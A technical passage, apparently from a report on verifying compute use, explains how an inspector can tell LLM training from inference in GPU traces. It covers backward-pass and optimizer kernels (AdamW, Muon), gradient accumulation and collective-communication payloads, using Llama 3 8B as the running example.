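Each normalization in Llama 3 8B multiplies a token's 4,096 entries by trained scales, one per entry. All tokens share these scales, so their gradient is a sum over tokens and contains only 4,096 numbers. PyTorch calls the backward operator of the related layer normalization `native_layer_norm_backward`. If a developer builds a normalization from basic operators, its backward pass consists of generic multiplications and sums.

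The generic part can be very large. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the AI Training Platform Team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, profiles one training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. These are not GPUs, but they also run programs as sequences of kernels. Operators other than matrix multiplication make up 91.3% of the 206,503 compute kernel launches in the trace, and number-format conversions alone account for 40,063. The team attributes part of this to autograd, which expands normalization and some other functions into long chains of small operators. Few of these operators have names that would be useful to an inspector.

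The token table, or embedding, gives a clearer sign of training, because an inference server has no reason to write to an array of gradients for it. In the forward pass the GPU only copies rows out of the table. In the backward pass it adds each token's gradient to that token's row in the gradient array, and PyTorch's *Template Function at::symint::embedding_backward* documents an operator for this. A batch of 8,192 tokens can update at most 8,192 of the 128,000 rows, but the array is normally as large as the whole table, about 524 million numbers.

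The backward pass begins at the loss. For cross-entropy loss, −log p of the correct token, the gradient with respect to each token's score is p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the gradient for its score is −0.1, so a higher score would reduce the loss. If the loss is averaged over positions, each gradient is also divided by the number of positions. For 8,192 tokens, there are about a billion of these gradients.

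In ordinary PyTorch, the corresponding operators are `nll_loss_backward` and `_log_softmax_backward_data`. The forward loss is weaker evidence of training than either operator, because developers also compute it when evaluating a finished model. Some training libraries compute the loss gradient during the forward pass to save memory, in which case neither backward operator appears.

### Expert models and fused kernels

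Many large models are mixtures of experts. They replace the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the experts, and send each token to only a few. A grouped GEMM performs the matrix multiplications for all the experts in one kernel, even though each receives a different number of tokens.

Uneven token counts determine the number of rows per expert in a forward grouped GEMM, but the inner dimension in a weight gradient. The weight-gradient kernel therefore has to be organized differently, which makes it easier to recognize by name. MaxText, Google's open-source training software, uses `gmm` for the forward multiplication and the input gradient, and `tgmm` for the weight gradient. With an optional backend, the names become `ragged_dot` and `ragged_dot_general`. DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's matrix multiplication library, also has dedicated weight-gradient kernels.

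The trace in *SLAI T-Rex* has the same division. These are five of its most time-consuming kernels, with their shares of compute time outside communication:

| Kernel | Task | Calls | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SparseAttnSharedkvGrad` | Attention, backward | 224 | 16.9% |
| `MatMulV3` | Ordinary matrix multiplication | 5,600 | 12.8% |
| `GroupedMatmul` | Expert multiplication | 1,344 | 9.5% |
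| `SparseLightningIndexerGradKLLoss` | Gradient for the part that selects tokens for attention | 96 | 5.5% |
| `GmmAddKernel` | Weight gradients of the experts | 448 | 4.7% |

The three gradient kernels take 27% of the time but make up only 0.4% of the launches. An inspector who sorted the trace by total time would find a gradient kernel at the top, but would probably find generic kernels by sampling launches at random. Two of the three have "Grad" in their names. The other has `Add`, which probably means that it adds its result to an existing gradient. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* defines a GEMM as C = αAB + βC, which can accumulate gradients over several backward passes when β = 1.

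Fusion can combine a backward GEMM with the work that follows it. NVIDIA's *Grouped GEMM + dSwiGLU (SM100)* describes such a kernel in cuDNN, a library of neural-network routines, for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. SwiGLU is the name for the middle of the feed-forward block, where SiLU of the gate output g multiplies the up output u. The kernel starts with a grouped GEMM, which in the backward pass gives r, the gradient that arrives from the down projection. It then computes the gradients of both branches without first writing r to memory:

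du = r · g · σ(g)

dg = r · u · σ(g) · (1 + g · (1 − σ(g)))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, and g · σ(g) is SiLU. The actual kernel also scales both results by the probability with which the model chose the expert and returns a gradient for that probability.

An inspector who counts only separate GEMMs and SiLU operators would miss this step, but the fused kernel is recognizable by its input and output. It takes the values of g and u saved from the forward pass as an extra input, and its output is twice as wide as the result of its multiplication because it holds two gradients. The kernel's name is less likely to last, since NVIDIA already labels the interface as legacy and directs new users to a more general one called Grouped GEMM + dGLU.

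### Forward kernels inside the backward pass

Intermediate values saved for the backward pass take up a lot of memory. With 8,192 tokens at two bytes per number, the gate output, the up output and their product take 705 MB in each layer of Llama 3 8B, or 22.5 GB over 32 layers. The layer inputs take only 67 MB each, or 2.1 GB in total. Developers can therefore save only the inputs and rerun each layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it, a technique called activation recomputation or activation checkpointing.

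If developers apply activation recomputation to every layer, the GPU first runs the normal forward pass through layers 1 to 32. It then repeats the forward pass of layer 32 and runs that layer's backward pass, does the same for layer 31, and continues down to layer 1. Each projection takes four GEMMs instead of three, and the backward phase takes about three times as much compute as the forward phase.

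Recomputation can mislead an inspector who looks at a short window, because it adds forward kernels with ordinary shapes to the backward phase, and these look like prefill. Over a longer window, recomputation is itself a clue that the workload is training, because a server would not run the forward pass of its layers in reverse order. The layers have identical shapes, so a list of kernels won't show which layer is running, but it will show forward and backward work alternating layer by layer.

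AMD's *Generate a PyTorch performance report* (2026) describes how TraceLens identifies recomputed operators. With the option `--detect_recompute`, the tool searches the host call tree for `recompute_fn`, a function in PyTorch's checkpointing file, and marks every operator beneath it as recomputed. TraceLens then reports the time for recomputed and other operators separately. The method needs the Python calls in the trace, so it fails on a list of kernels or on a graph replay without those calls. It might also miss recomputation in a training framework with its own version of checkpointing, because it looks only for `recompute_fn`.

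Kernel counts can fill some of this gap. Without recomputation, there should be as many forward attention kernels as backward ones, as in AMD's earlier example with eight of each. Full recomputation would give 16 forward and 8 backward. The expert kernels in *SLAI T-Rex* may be a real case of recomputation. The trace has 448 weight-gradient calls, so without recomputation there should be 448 forward multiplications and 448 input gradients, or 896 calls to `GroupedMatmul`. There are 1,344, which is 448 more. Running every forward multiplication twice would account for the difference, though the counts alone can't rule out another explanation.

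### Backward-pass timing in Llama 3 8B

The best measurements of the running example come from Kurzynski and colleagues, whose tool Chopper aligns data from PyTorch's profiler with hardware counters by operation, layer and iteration. The profiler recorded kernel times and the mapping from forward to backward kernels. The team collected the counters in separate runs, two or three at a time, because collecting them forces kernels to run one after another, which distorts their timing. They analysed the last ten of each run's 20 iterations on synthetic text.

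The backward pass took the longest and the optimizer the least time, which is consistent with their operation counts. GEMMs took 60% of forward and backward time, most of it in the feed-forward block. Attention took about as long as the largest GEMM with sequences of about 4,000 tokens, and longer with sequences of 8,000, because its computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

Individual kernels were less predictable. Backward FlashAttention took longer for a batch of one sequence than for a batch of two, which requires twice the computation. Kurzynski and colleagues attribute this to a poor implementation for single sequences. The 2.5-to-one ratio derived above therefore does not reliably predict attention's running time on these chips.

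Communication between the GPUs also distorted durations. Every layer has two normalizations that do identical work, but one ran more slowly in the backward pass under the older of the two tested versions of PyTorch's weight-sharding software. About 90% of its running time overlapped with communication, while the other had no overlap. On a few GPUs with almost no overlap, the backward multiplication for the up projection ran 15–20% faster than the median. The newer version also let the GPUs run essentially the same compute kernels at clock speeds at least 20% higher. An inspector trying to recognize a weight gradient by its duration would have to allow for all of these effects.

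The time needed to accumulate gradients for the optimizer stayed the same across batch sizes and sequence lengths, since there is one gradient per weight however much text the model processes. Most other backward work grows with the number of tokens, so timing can help somewhat to distinguish gradient accumulation from it.

The study covers one model on one machine and has no matching serving run, so it can't provide the false-alarm rate *b* for any of these patterns. It also illustrates why the choice of window matters. In the run with an optimizer phase, the optimizer ran only at iteration 15, so the ten analysed iterations contained ten backward passes and one optimizer step.

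## Optimizer kernels

Unlike the backward pass, the optimizer step changes the model's weights, which ordinary serving doesn't require. An optimizer kernel is therefore stronger evidence of training than a gradient computation alone. However, the step is short and so easy to miss, and with Muon, a newer optimizer, it consists largely of matrix multiplications, which are also common in inference.

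### The AdamW update

AdamW has been the usual optimizer for language models for years. For every weight it keeps two running averages, m for the gradient and v for the square of the gradient. The algorithm in PyTorch's *AdamW* comes down to four assignments:

w ← w − η · λ · w

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w ← w − η · (m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)) / (√(v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)) + ε)

Here w is the weight, g is its gradient and t is the step number. The learning rate η scales the whole change, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly the two averages change, and ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ corrects for this.

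PyTorch's defaults for AdamW are η = 0.001, λ = 0.01, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. If the first gradient is 0.2, m becomes 0.02 and v becomes 0.00004. The corrections turn these into 0.2 and 0.04, and 0.2 / √0.04 = 1, so the weight falls by 0.001. A first gradient of 2 would change the weight by the same amount, because AdamW divides out the size of the gradients.

Large training runs usually compute with 16-bit weights but update a 32-bit copy, the master weights. The memory traffic for each weight is then:

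| Array | Bytes read | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 0 |
| Master weight | 4 | 4 |
| Average m | 4 | 4 |
| Average v | 4 | 4 |
| 16-bit weight | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The optimizer step performs about 16 operations per weight, or roughly half an operation per byte. This is hundreds of times below the H100's balance point of 295 operations per byte, so the step is strongly memory-bound. The amount of work does not depend on the number of tokens, and Kurzynski and colleagues found that the step took the same time at every batch size and sequence length.

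### Loop, foreach and fused implementations

An optimizer has to apply this update to every weight tensor. Llama 3 8B has 291: nine in each layer, plus the token table, the final normalization and the final projection. PyTorch's *torch.optim* (2025) describes three ways to do it.

The simplest optimizer implementation loops over the tensors and launches about eight small kernels for each. The GPU then spends much of its time waiting for Python and for kernel launches, according to a reply in the forum thread *FusedAdam optimizer in Nvidia AMP package*. The foreach implementation applies each operation to a whole list of tensors at once. The fused implementation also combines the eight operations into one kernel, which reads a weight, its gradient and its averages, does all the arithmetic and writes the results back.

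The launch counts below are estimates for Llama 3 8B with every tensor split evenly across eight GPUs. They follow from PyTorch's *MultiTensorApply.cuh*, which cuts tensors into chunks of 65,536 numbers and puts at most 320 chunks, or about 21 million numbers, into one launch.

| Implementation | Operators in the trace | Kernels in the trace | Launches per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | `aten::lerp_`, `aten::addcmul_`, `aten::addcdiv_` and others | Ordinary elementwise kernels | About 2,300 |
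| Foreach | `aten::_foreach_lerp_`, `aten::_foreach_addcdiv_` and others | `multi_tensor_apply_kernel` with `TensorListMetadata` | About 400 |
| Fused | `aten::_fused_adamw_` | `multi_tensor_apply_kernel` with `FusedOptimizerTensorListMetadata` | About 50 |

PyTorch's *Add support for 32KB multi_tensor_apply kernel arguments* lets one launch take a longer list of tensors, so newer versions may need fewer launches. The names have been more stable. PyTorch's *Function at::_fused_adamw* documents the fused operator, and a final underscore on the operator's name in a trace marks the version that overwrites its inputs. Kernel names can be very long. The profile in PyTorch's *Use int64_t for indexing in `multi_tensor_apply`* shows only the beginning of each, which is enough to distinguish `FusedOptimizerTensor` from `TensorListMetadata`.

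PyTorch uses the foreach version of AdamW by default. The fused version is faster and stable on NVIDIA GPUs, but PyTorch's developers want more experience with it before they make it the default. An inspector who searches a kernel list for "adam" could therefore miss a training job that uses PyTorch's default optimizer settings. If the trace includes host events, the inspector can instead search for `Optimizer.step#AdamW.step`, the event that PyTorch wraps around the whole optimizer step.

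Other libraries have their own fused kernels. NVIDIA's Apex introduced one, and *FusedAdam*, from Microsoft's large-scale training library DeepSpeed, describes the same design, which updates all of a model's parameters in "one or a few kernel launches". NVIDIA's *multi_tensor.h* lists the current functions of Transformer Engine, a library for training in low-precision formats. The basic one is `nvte_multi_tensor_adam_cuda`, with variants for 8-bit weights, CUDA graphs and master weights. These are host functions, so they don't appear in a trace that contains only GPU kernels.

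`torch.compile` can produce optimizer kernels without "adam" in their names. In the developer discussion *Performance Comparison between Torch.Compile and APEX optimizers*, compiling the optimizer step produced a kernel named `triton_for_fused_0`. The prefix indicates work on a list of tensors, but the name doesn't identify the optimizer.

### Why `multi_tensor_apply` does not prove an optimizer step

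`multi_tensor_apply_kernel` is a general launcher. Its body is a single line that passes each chunk to the function the caller supplies, which could be an optimizer's AdamW update or another program's addition.

The launcher can apply a wide range of functions. PyTorch's *torch.foreach* (2026) documents a new public interface for operations over lists of tensors, including absolute values, copies, norms and matrix multiplication, and many of these operations can use the launcher. PyTorch's *test_foreach* checks for the kernel name in a profile to confirm that an operation took the fast path, whether or not the operation is related to training. A server might launch the same kernel to copy new weights into a list of tensors or to average two finished models.

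An inspector should therefore read the rest of the name. In the fused version, the name includes `FusedAdamMathFunctor`, which is defined in PyTorch's *fused_adam_utils.cuh* and which serving a model does not require. The foreach version has no such label, but its sequence of operators identifies Adam almost as well: a `lerp` for m, an `addcmul` for v, a square root, and an `addcdiv` for the weight, all on lists of the same sizes. Copying or averaging models would not need a square root.

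Even a genuine AdamW kernel doesn't show what the job was training. Researchers also use AdamW to fit small classifiers to a finished model's activations, or to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. The number of launches helps indicate how many weights the job trained. Fifty full launches of 21 million weights each cover about a billion, while a small classifier fits in one launch.

### How long the step takes

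Splitting the roughly eight billion weights of the running example over eight GPUs leaves one billion for each. Developers have little choice about splitting them, because the master weights and the two averages alone take 96 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on a standard H100. Each GPU then moves 30 bytes for each of its billion weights, and at 3.35 trillion bytes per second this takes

30 × 10⁹ / (3.35 × 10¹²) = 0.009 seconds

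The forward and backward passes take far longer than the optimizer step. If each GPU processes 8,192 tokens, the projections need about 6 × 7.5 billion × 8,192 operations, or 369 trillion, and attention adds about 31 trillion. At 400 trillion operations per second, close to the rate in AMD's earlier example, the two passes take about one second. The optimizer step therefore takes less than 1% of the training step, although the change from compute-bound to memory-bound work may be visible in power measurements.

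Only a well-written fused kernel approaches the lower bound of nine milliseconds. The foreach version reads and writes whole arrays in each of its eight operations, which adds up to about 80 bytes per weight and 24 milliseconds. In the traces of Kurzynski and colleagues, the optimizer phase consisted of many small kernels with large gaps between them, and the gaps shrank considerably in the newer version of PyTorch's sharding software. The optimizer also started late because it had to wait for the last gradients from the other GPUs.

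An inspector can use the run time of the optimizer kernels to estimate the largest number of weights a GPU could be updating. Without tensor shapes, few other kernels give as much information about the size of the trained part. On an H100, each millisecond of fused AdamW work corresponds to at most about 110 million weights, so adding up the kernel times in one step gives the upper limit for that GPU. This helps to distinguish training a large model from tuning a small adapter.

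### Clipping, loss scaling and master weights

Several smaller operations usually run just before or after the update. They also process every gradient or every weight, which makes the optimizer phase longer and easier to recognize.

Gradient clipping protects a run from occasional very large gradients. The GPU squares all the gradients, sums the squares and takes the square root to get the gradient norm. If the norm exceeds a limit, the GPU scales every gradient down by the same factor. For example, if the norm is 4 and the limit is 1, each gradient shrinks to a quarter of its value. PyTorch's usual function multiplies by a factor of 1 when the norm is within the limit, so the same kernels run whether or not the gradients need clipping. They move about 12 bytes per weight, which adds 3.6 milliseconds in the running example.

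In a trace, gradient clipping appears as `aten::_foreach_norm` followed by `aten::_foreach_mul_`. Apex computes the norm with `L2NormFunctor`, which also runs through `multi_tensor_apply` (source file *multi_tensor_l2norm_kernel*). The norm depends on every gradient in the model, so no GPU can finish clipping before the whole backward pass is over. The backward pass, norm, scaling and update therefore occur in a fixed order, even when the trace doesn't preserve their names.

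Loss scaling is used for training in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers well below 0.00000006 to zero. A gradient of 0.00000001 would therefore become zero. If the program multiplies the loss by 65,536, the chain rule scales every gradient by the same factor, and this one becomes 0.00066. The optimizer must then divide the gradients by that factor. If any gradient has overflowed to infinity, the program skips the update and tries a smaller factor.

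When a training job uses loss scaling, most PyTorch optimizers need a separate operation, launched through `multi_tensor_apply`, to check the gradients for overflow and rescale them. With fused AdamW, a separate operation still checks for overflow and sets a flag, but the AdamW kernel rescales the gradients itself and returns immediately if the flag is set. A trace can therefore contain a fused AdamW kernel that changed no weights, though it would run for much less time than its neighbours. Some training jobs don't use loss scaling, because many developers, including Kurzynski and colleagues, train in BF16, a 16-bit format with the same range as 32-bit numbers.

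BF16 still needs master weights because it has few digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect, however often the optimizer repeats it. The 32-bit master copy accumulates these small changes. The program then converts it to BF16 for the next forward pass, either in a separate copy kernel or inside the optimizer kernel. One variant in Transformer Engine keeps only the "remainder bits" in its master array, presumably because the BF16 weight already holds the other half of each 32-bit number. Format conversion alone is weak evidence of training because servers also convert weights when they load a model.

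Finally, the program has to clear the old gradients before the next step. Older versions of PyTorch filled them with zeros by default, which required a kernel. The current default, described in PyTorch's *Muon*, discards the arrays instead and launches no kernel. An inspector using an old list of training signatures might expect zeroing kernels that the current default doesn't launch.

### Muon and optimizer steps made of GEMMs

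Everything so far assumes that the optimizer treats each weight separately. Muon updates a whole weight matrix together, and it has spread quickly among developers of large models. *Gram Newton-Schulz* names Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5 as models trained with it. Liu, Chengze and colleagues (2026), in *DMuon-2*, also cite DeepSeek's use of Muon, and used their own version to train two models for robots. The update is

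M ← μ · M + G

W ← W − η · NS(M)

where W is the weight matrix, G its gradient, M a running sum of gradients and μ a number such as 0.95. NS stands for the Newton-Schulz iteration. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. Newton-Schulz brings the singular values close to 1, so that the update has similar strength in all directions. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result X, and then repeats three lines five times:

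A = X · Xᵀ

B = b · A + c · A²

X ← a · X + B · X

With PyTorch's default constants (a = 3.4445, b = −4.775, c = 2.0315), each round turns a singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. Singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 both end up at about 0.7 after five rounds. The result is only roughly orthogonal, which is good enough for training.

Each round contains three matrix multiplications, so each weight matrix needs 15. The layers of Llama 3 8B have 224 matrices, which makes 3,360 GEMMs per optimizer step, against 672 for the same matrices in one forward and backward pass. *DMuon* (2026) likewise finds that Newton-Schulz dominates Muon's cost. For a matrix with sides n and m, where n is the shorter, the five rounds take

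5 · (4mn² + 2n³)

operations. That is 5.5 trillion for the gate projection and 666 trillion for all 224 matrices. Eight GPUs that shared the work evenly would need about 0.21 seconds at 400 trillion operations per second, more than twenty times as long as AdamW. Next to one second of forward and backward work, this is about 17% of the training step. *Gram Newton-Schulz* gives a range of 2% to 17% of total time, depending on the batch size and the cluster.

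A Muon step is therefore easier to capture in a short recording than an AdamW step, but harder to recognize. *Dion3* (2026) notes that programs typically run the last line of each round with `torch.baddbmm`, which multiplies two matrices and adds a third. AMD's TraceLens puts this operator in its `GEMM` category, along with the multiplications of prefill, so its category totals would hide much of the optimizer step.

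The shapes are more helpful. For the gate projection they are:

| Multiplication | M | N | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| X · Xᵀ | 4,096 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| A · A | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| B · X | 4,096 | 14,336 | 4,096 |

None of these dimensions is a token count, so the shapes stay fixed when the batch size changes, unlike those of the forward and backward projections. A single GEMM can still be ambiguous, since a prefill of exactly 4,096 tokens gives the gate projection the same dimensions as B · X. Five repetitions of the whole group are much harder to attribute to serving.

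Newer kernels change this pattern. Both X · Xᵀ and A² are symmetric, so a GPU can compute half of the result and copy the rest. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a custom kernel that does this, and *Dion3* provides another for NVIDIA chips. *Gram Newton-Schulz* rearranges the calculation so that most of it runs on the small square matrix. This cuts orthogonalization time by 40–50% but raises the number of GEMMs per matrix from 15 to 19, so a rule that matches exactly 15 would miss it.

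Muon also changes how the optimizer's work is divided among GPUs, because Newton-Schulz needs the whole matrix, while AdamW can update any slice independently. The simple solution is to gather every matrix on every GPU and repeat the calculation, which would take about 1.7 seconds per step in the running example. Liu and colleagues instead assign each matrix to one GPU, which collects its gradient, runs Newton-Schulz once and sends out the new weights. On 256 H100s, their median training speed was 1.05 times that of AdamW with PyTorch's standard sharding. An inspector who watched one of those GPUs would see Newton-Schulz only for the matrices assigned to it.

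Developers who train with Muon apply it only to the matrices inside the layers and still use AdamW for the token table, the final projection and the normalization scales. In Llama 3 8B these hold just over a billion weights, so each of the eight GPUs would run about 1.2 milliseconds of AdamW kernels per step. A search for AdamW names would still find the job, but an inspector who estimated the model's size from how long those kernels ran would get one billion weights instead of eight.

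PyTorch now includes Muon, and the released version updates matrices one at a time. In the newer PyTorch, `torch.optim.functional.muon` already has a foreach option, so Muon's kernel names are likely to change sooner than AdamW's.

### Gradient accumulation

Developers often want larger batches than their GPUs can hold, so they add up the gradients of several passes before each optimizer step. If two passes over equal amounts of text give gradients of 0.3 and 0.1 for some weight, one pass over all the text would have given their average, 0.2, apart from rounding.

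The optimizer step reads one gradient per weight whether that gradient comes from one pass or sixteen, so its kernels, their sizes and its 9-millisecond runtime do not change. Gradient clipping and clearing also happen once per step.

The optimizer step occurs less often when each update follows more passes. With sixteen passes, each GPU in the running example works for about 16 seconds between updates, and the eight GPUs together process about a million tokens. AdamW's share of the time falls from 0.9% to 0.06%, and Muon's from 17% to about 1.3%. A recording of a few seconds would then usually contain backward passes but no optimizer kernels.

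## Gradient reduction and the communication kernels of serving

GPUs that train a model together combine their gradients before the optimizer step. A server has no gradients, so this operation is specific to training, but the kernels that perform it are much less so because they come from general communication libraries. A server that splits a model across several GPUs may call the same libraries thousands of times for one request.

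### Four collective operations

A collective is a communication operation in which every GPU of a group takes part. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines the collectives in NCCL, the company's communication library. AMD's *Collective Operations* gives the same definitions for AMD chips, down to function names such as `ncclAllGather`. Suppose four GPUs start with four numbers each:

| GPU | Start | After all-reduce | After reduce-scatter | After all-to-all |
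|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
| B | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 2222 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 |
| C | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 3333 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 |
| D | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 4444 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

All-reduce adds the four arrays entry by entry and gives every GPU the whole result. Reduce-scatter computes the same sums but leaves each GPU with only its own quarter. All-gather does no arithmetic and copies every GPU's piece to all the others, so it would turn the reduce-scatter column into the all-reduce column. In all-to-all, each GPU sends a different piece to each of the others. A program can always replace an all-reduce with a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, which is one reason a list of suspicious collectives would not work well.

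### Gradients and weights in training

In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. An all-reduce sums the gradients across GPUs so that all copies receive the same update. Llama 3 8B has about eight billion gradients, or 16 GB at two bytes each. Training programs normally send them in pieces while the backward pass runs, so one training step produces many all-reduce kernels whose payloads add up to 16 GB.

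Kurzynski and colleagues used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each of the eight GPUs permanently stores only an eighth of the weights, gradients and optimizer averages. Before a layer's forward pass, an all-gather assembles its weights on every GPU, and the program deletes the assembled copy afterwards. A second all-gather assembles the weights again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then sums the layer's gradients and leaves each GPU with the eighth that its optimizer needs.

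A layer of Llama 3 8B has 218 million weights, so each of these three collectives handles 436 MB at two bytes per number. Over the whole model, each GPU receives about 14 GB in each of the two rounds of all-gathers and another 14 GB in the reduce-scatters, or 42 GB per step. With plain data parallelism, it receives about 28 GB using the usual ring algorithm, in which each GPU passes pieces to its neighbour. Sharding saves memory but increases traffic by about 50%.

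Gradient clipping adds a four-byte all-reduce to sharded training. Clipping requires the norm of all the gradients, but each GPU can only sum the squares of its own, so the GPUs use the all-reduce to combine their sums. It runs between the last reduce-scatter and the optimizer kernels. It is easy to overlook, but it is evidence of training because serving has no obvious use for it.

Gradient accumulation makes some of this traffic less frequent. In plain data parallelism, each GPU usually adds up its own gradients and runs the all-reduce only after the last pass. With the sixteen passes of the earlier example, the 16 GB would move between the GPUs about once every 16 seconds, so a short recording could miss both the transfer and the optimizer step. A sharded job still has to gather weights in every pass.

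All-gathers of whole layers are not enough to prove training, because evaluating a sharded model also requires assembling each layer for the forward pass. A reduce-scatter of a weight-sized array is much better evidence, because evaluation produces no array of that size to sum across GPUs.

### Tensor parallelism

Serving usually uses tensor parallelism instead, which divides each weight matrix among the GPUs so that they all work on the same tokens at the same time. In Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, each GPU would compute four of the 32 query heads and an eighth of the feed-forward block's 14,336 entries.

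The GPUs must communicate at the attention output projection and the down projection, because each GPU holds only some of the inputs to those projections. Suppose an output is 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13, and one GPU holds the 2 and the 5 while another holds the 3 and the 1. They compute 10 and 3, and an all-reduce adds the two. Every layer therefore needs two all-reduces, each with one vector of 4,096 numbers per token.

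Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, counted these operations in PyTorch profiler traces. They served Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same dimensions as the running example, with vLLM on NVIDIA H100s. For a single request with a 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer, they found:

| Phase | Collective | Calls | Shape |
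|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | All-reduce | 65 | 128 × 4,096 |
| Prefill | Gather | 1 | 64,128 |
| Decode | All-reduce | 8,255 | 1 × 4,096 |
| Decode | Gather | 127 | 64,128 |

The 65 all-reduces consist of two for each of the 32 layers and one for the token embedding table. Decode repeats them in each of its 127 steps. The gather collects the next-token scores on one GPU, and its size shows how many GPUs share the model. Each GPU held 64,128 scores when two GPUs shared the model and 32,064 when four did. The number and shape of the all-reduces did not change.

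When training uses tensor parallelism, its forward pass contains the same all-reduces as prefill, and its backward pass adds two more per layer. When each GPU holds only some of a projection's outputs, it computes only part of the sum in the input gradient dY · Wᵀ, so the GPUs have to add their parts together. These all-reduces have the same shape as the forward ones. Finding four per layer instead of two is some evidence of a backward pass, but an inspector needs to know where one pass ends and the next begins to count them correctly.

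Pipeline parallelism gives a clearer clue. If one GPU holds layers 1 to 16 and another holds layers 17 to 32, the first sends its results to the second. In the two-GPU test by Xu and colleagues, the trace contained two sends of 128 × 4,096 numbers for the prompt and 254 sends of 1 × 4,096 for decode. Serving needs to send these results only towards the later layers, while training also sends gradients of the same size back towards the earlier ones. The direction of traffic can therefore reveal a backward pass even when the operations are named only "send" and "receive".

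### Payloads in the running example

The names of collectives overlap almost completely between the two workloads. All-reduce dominates serving with tensor parallelism, and Xu and colleagues also recorded all-gathers when they combined it with pipeline parallelism. Payload is more informative, especially the way it changes with the batch. For Llama 3 8B with 16-bit numbers:

| Communication | Payload | Grows with |
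|---|---|---|
| All gradients of one training step | 16 GB | Number of weights |
| Gradients or weights of one layer | 436 MB | Number of weights |
| One tensor-parallel all-reduce, 8,192 prefill tokens | 64 MiB | Tokens in the batch |
| One tensor-parallel all-reduce, decode for 64 users | 512 KiB | Sequences in the batch |

The last two sizes are the token count multiplied by 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number. Larger models have wider vectors, but their decode messages are still small. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) reports decode messages of 128 KB to 1 MB for its workloads with a 70-billion-weight model.

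Heavy traffic between GPUs would not justify a suspicion of training, because serving can move data at a higher rate. The 65 all-reduces of the large prefill total 4.4 GB, and eight GPUs at the arithmetic rate assumed earlier could finish that pass in well under a tenth of a second. The training step exchanges 16 GB of gradients but takes about one second.

Traffic between separate machines distinguishes training from serving a little better, because tensor parallelism works badly over the slower links between them. When Xu and colleagues served a smaller Llama model on eight GPUs in two machines instead of four GPUs in one, the time per output token rose from about 0.86 to 11.56 milliseconds. Operators therefore have good reason to keep tensor-parallel traffic inside one machine, whereas a large training run has to combine gradients across all its machines. Models with many experts are an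 important exception, because serving them can also involve heavy traffic between machines.

The payload may be missing from the trace even without graph replay. Borzyk (2026), in *Understanding LLM Communication*, notes that NVIDIA's Nsight Systems times communication kernels to the nanosecond but records neither their message sizes nor which group of GPUs took part. NCCL's debug logs contain both but lack precise times. Borzyk's tool matches the two records with a sequence-alignment algorithm from bioinformatics. It needs no changes to the training program, but the logs must be switched on before the job runs. In tests with Megatron-LM, the standard formula for data-parallel traffic fitted the measurements very well, while the formulas for tensor and expert parallelism gave values that were too low. The data-parallel result supports checking a gradient payload against a model's size.

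### Timing and overlap

An inspector without message sizes might try to infer them from how long the kernels ran. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, use a model in which one all-reduce of M bytes among P GPUs takes

(P − 1) · (α + M / (P · β))

where α is a fixed delay and β the bandwidth between GPUs. Suppose α is one microsecond and β is 450 GB per second. With eight GPUs, the 64 MiB all-reduce then takes 137 microseconds, nearly all of it for moving data. The 512 KiB one takes 8 microseconds, of which 7 are fixed delay. Halving the decode batch would save only half a microsecond, so the duration of a decode all-reduce says very little about its payload.

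When payloads are large, the duration of a collective can mislead an inspector about its payload size. Weights and gradients don't grow with the batch, so their collectives in fully sharded training should take the same time at any batch size. Kurzynski and colleagues found that the median duration grew with the amount of computation anyway. If a larger batch doubled the collectives' duration, an inspector could mistake this for a doubled payload and wrongly conclude that the GPUs were exchanging activations, which do grow with the batch.

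Whether communication overlaps with computation is probably a better clue. Sharded training can fetch the next layer's weights while the GPU works on the current one. In Kurzynski and colleagues' runs, forward attention overlapped almost completely with communication at the smallest batch size. The exceptions came at the start and end of the iteration. The first few all-gathers ran one after another before much computation could start, which left a gap like the one before the optimizer. These two gaps help identify each training step even in a trace without operator names.

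In tensor-parallel serving, the next operation needs the result of the all-reduce, so the GPU usually waits for it. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (Jiang, Su et al., 2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM do not overlap this communication with computation by default. In its measurements on eight H200s with few simultaneous requests, all-reduces took up to 49% of prefill time and 19% of decode time. However, tensor-parallel training has the same dependency, and busy servers have enough work to hide some communication. Overlap is therefore mainly useful for recognizing sharded training, and its absence doesn't rule training out.

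### All-reduce kernels written for serving

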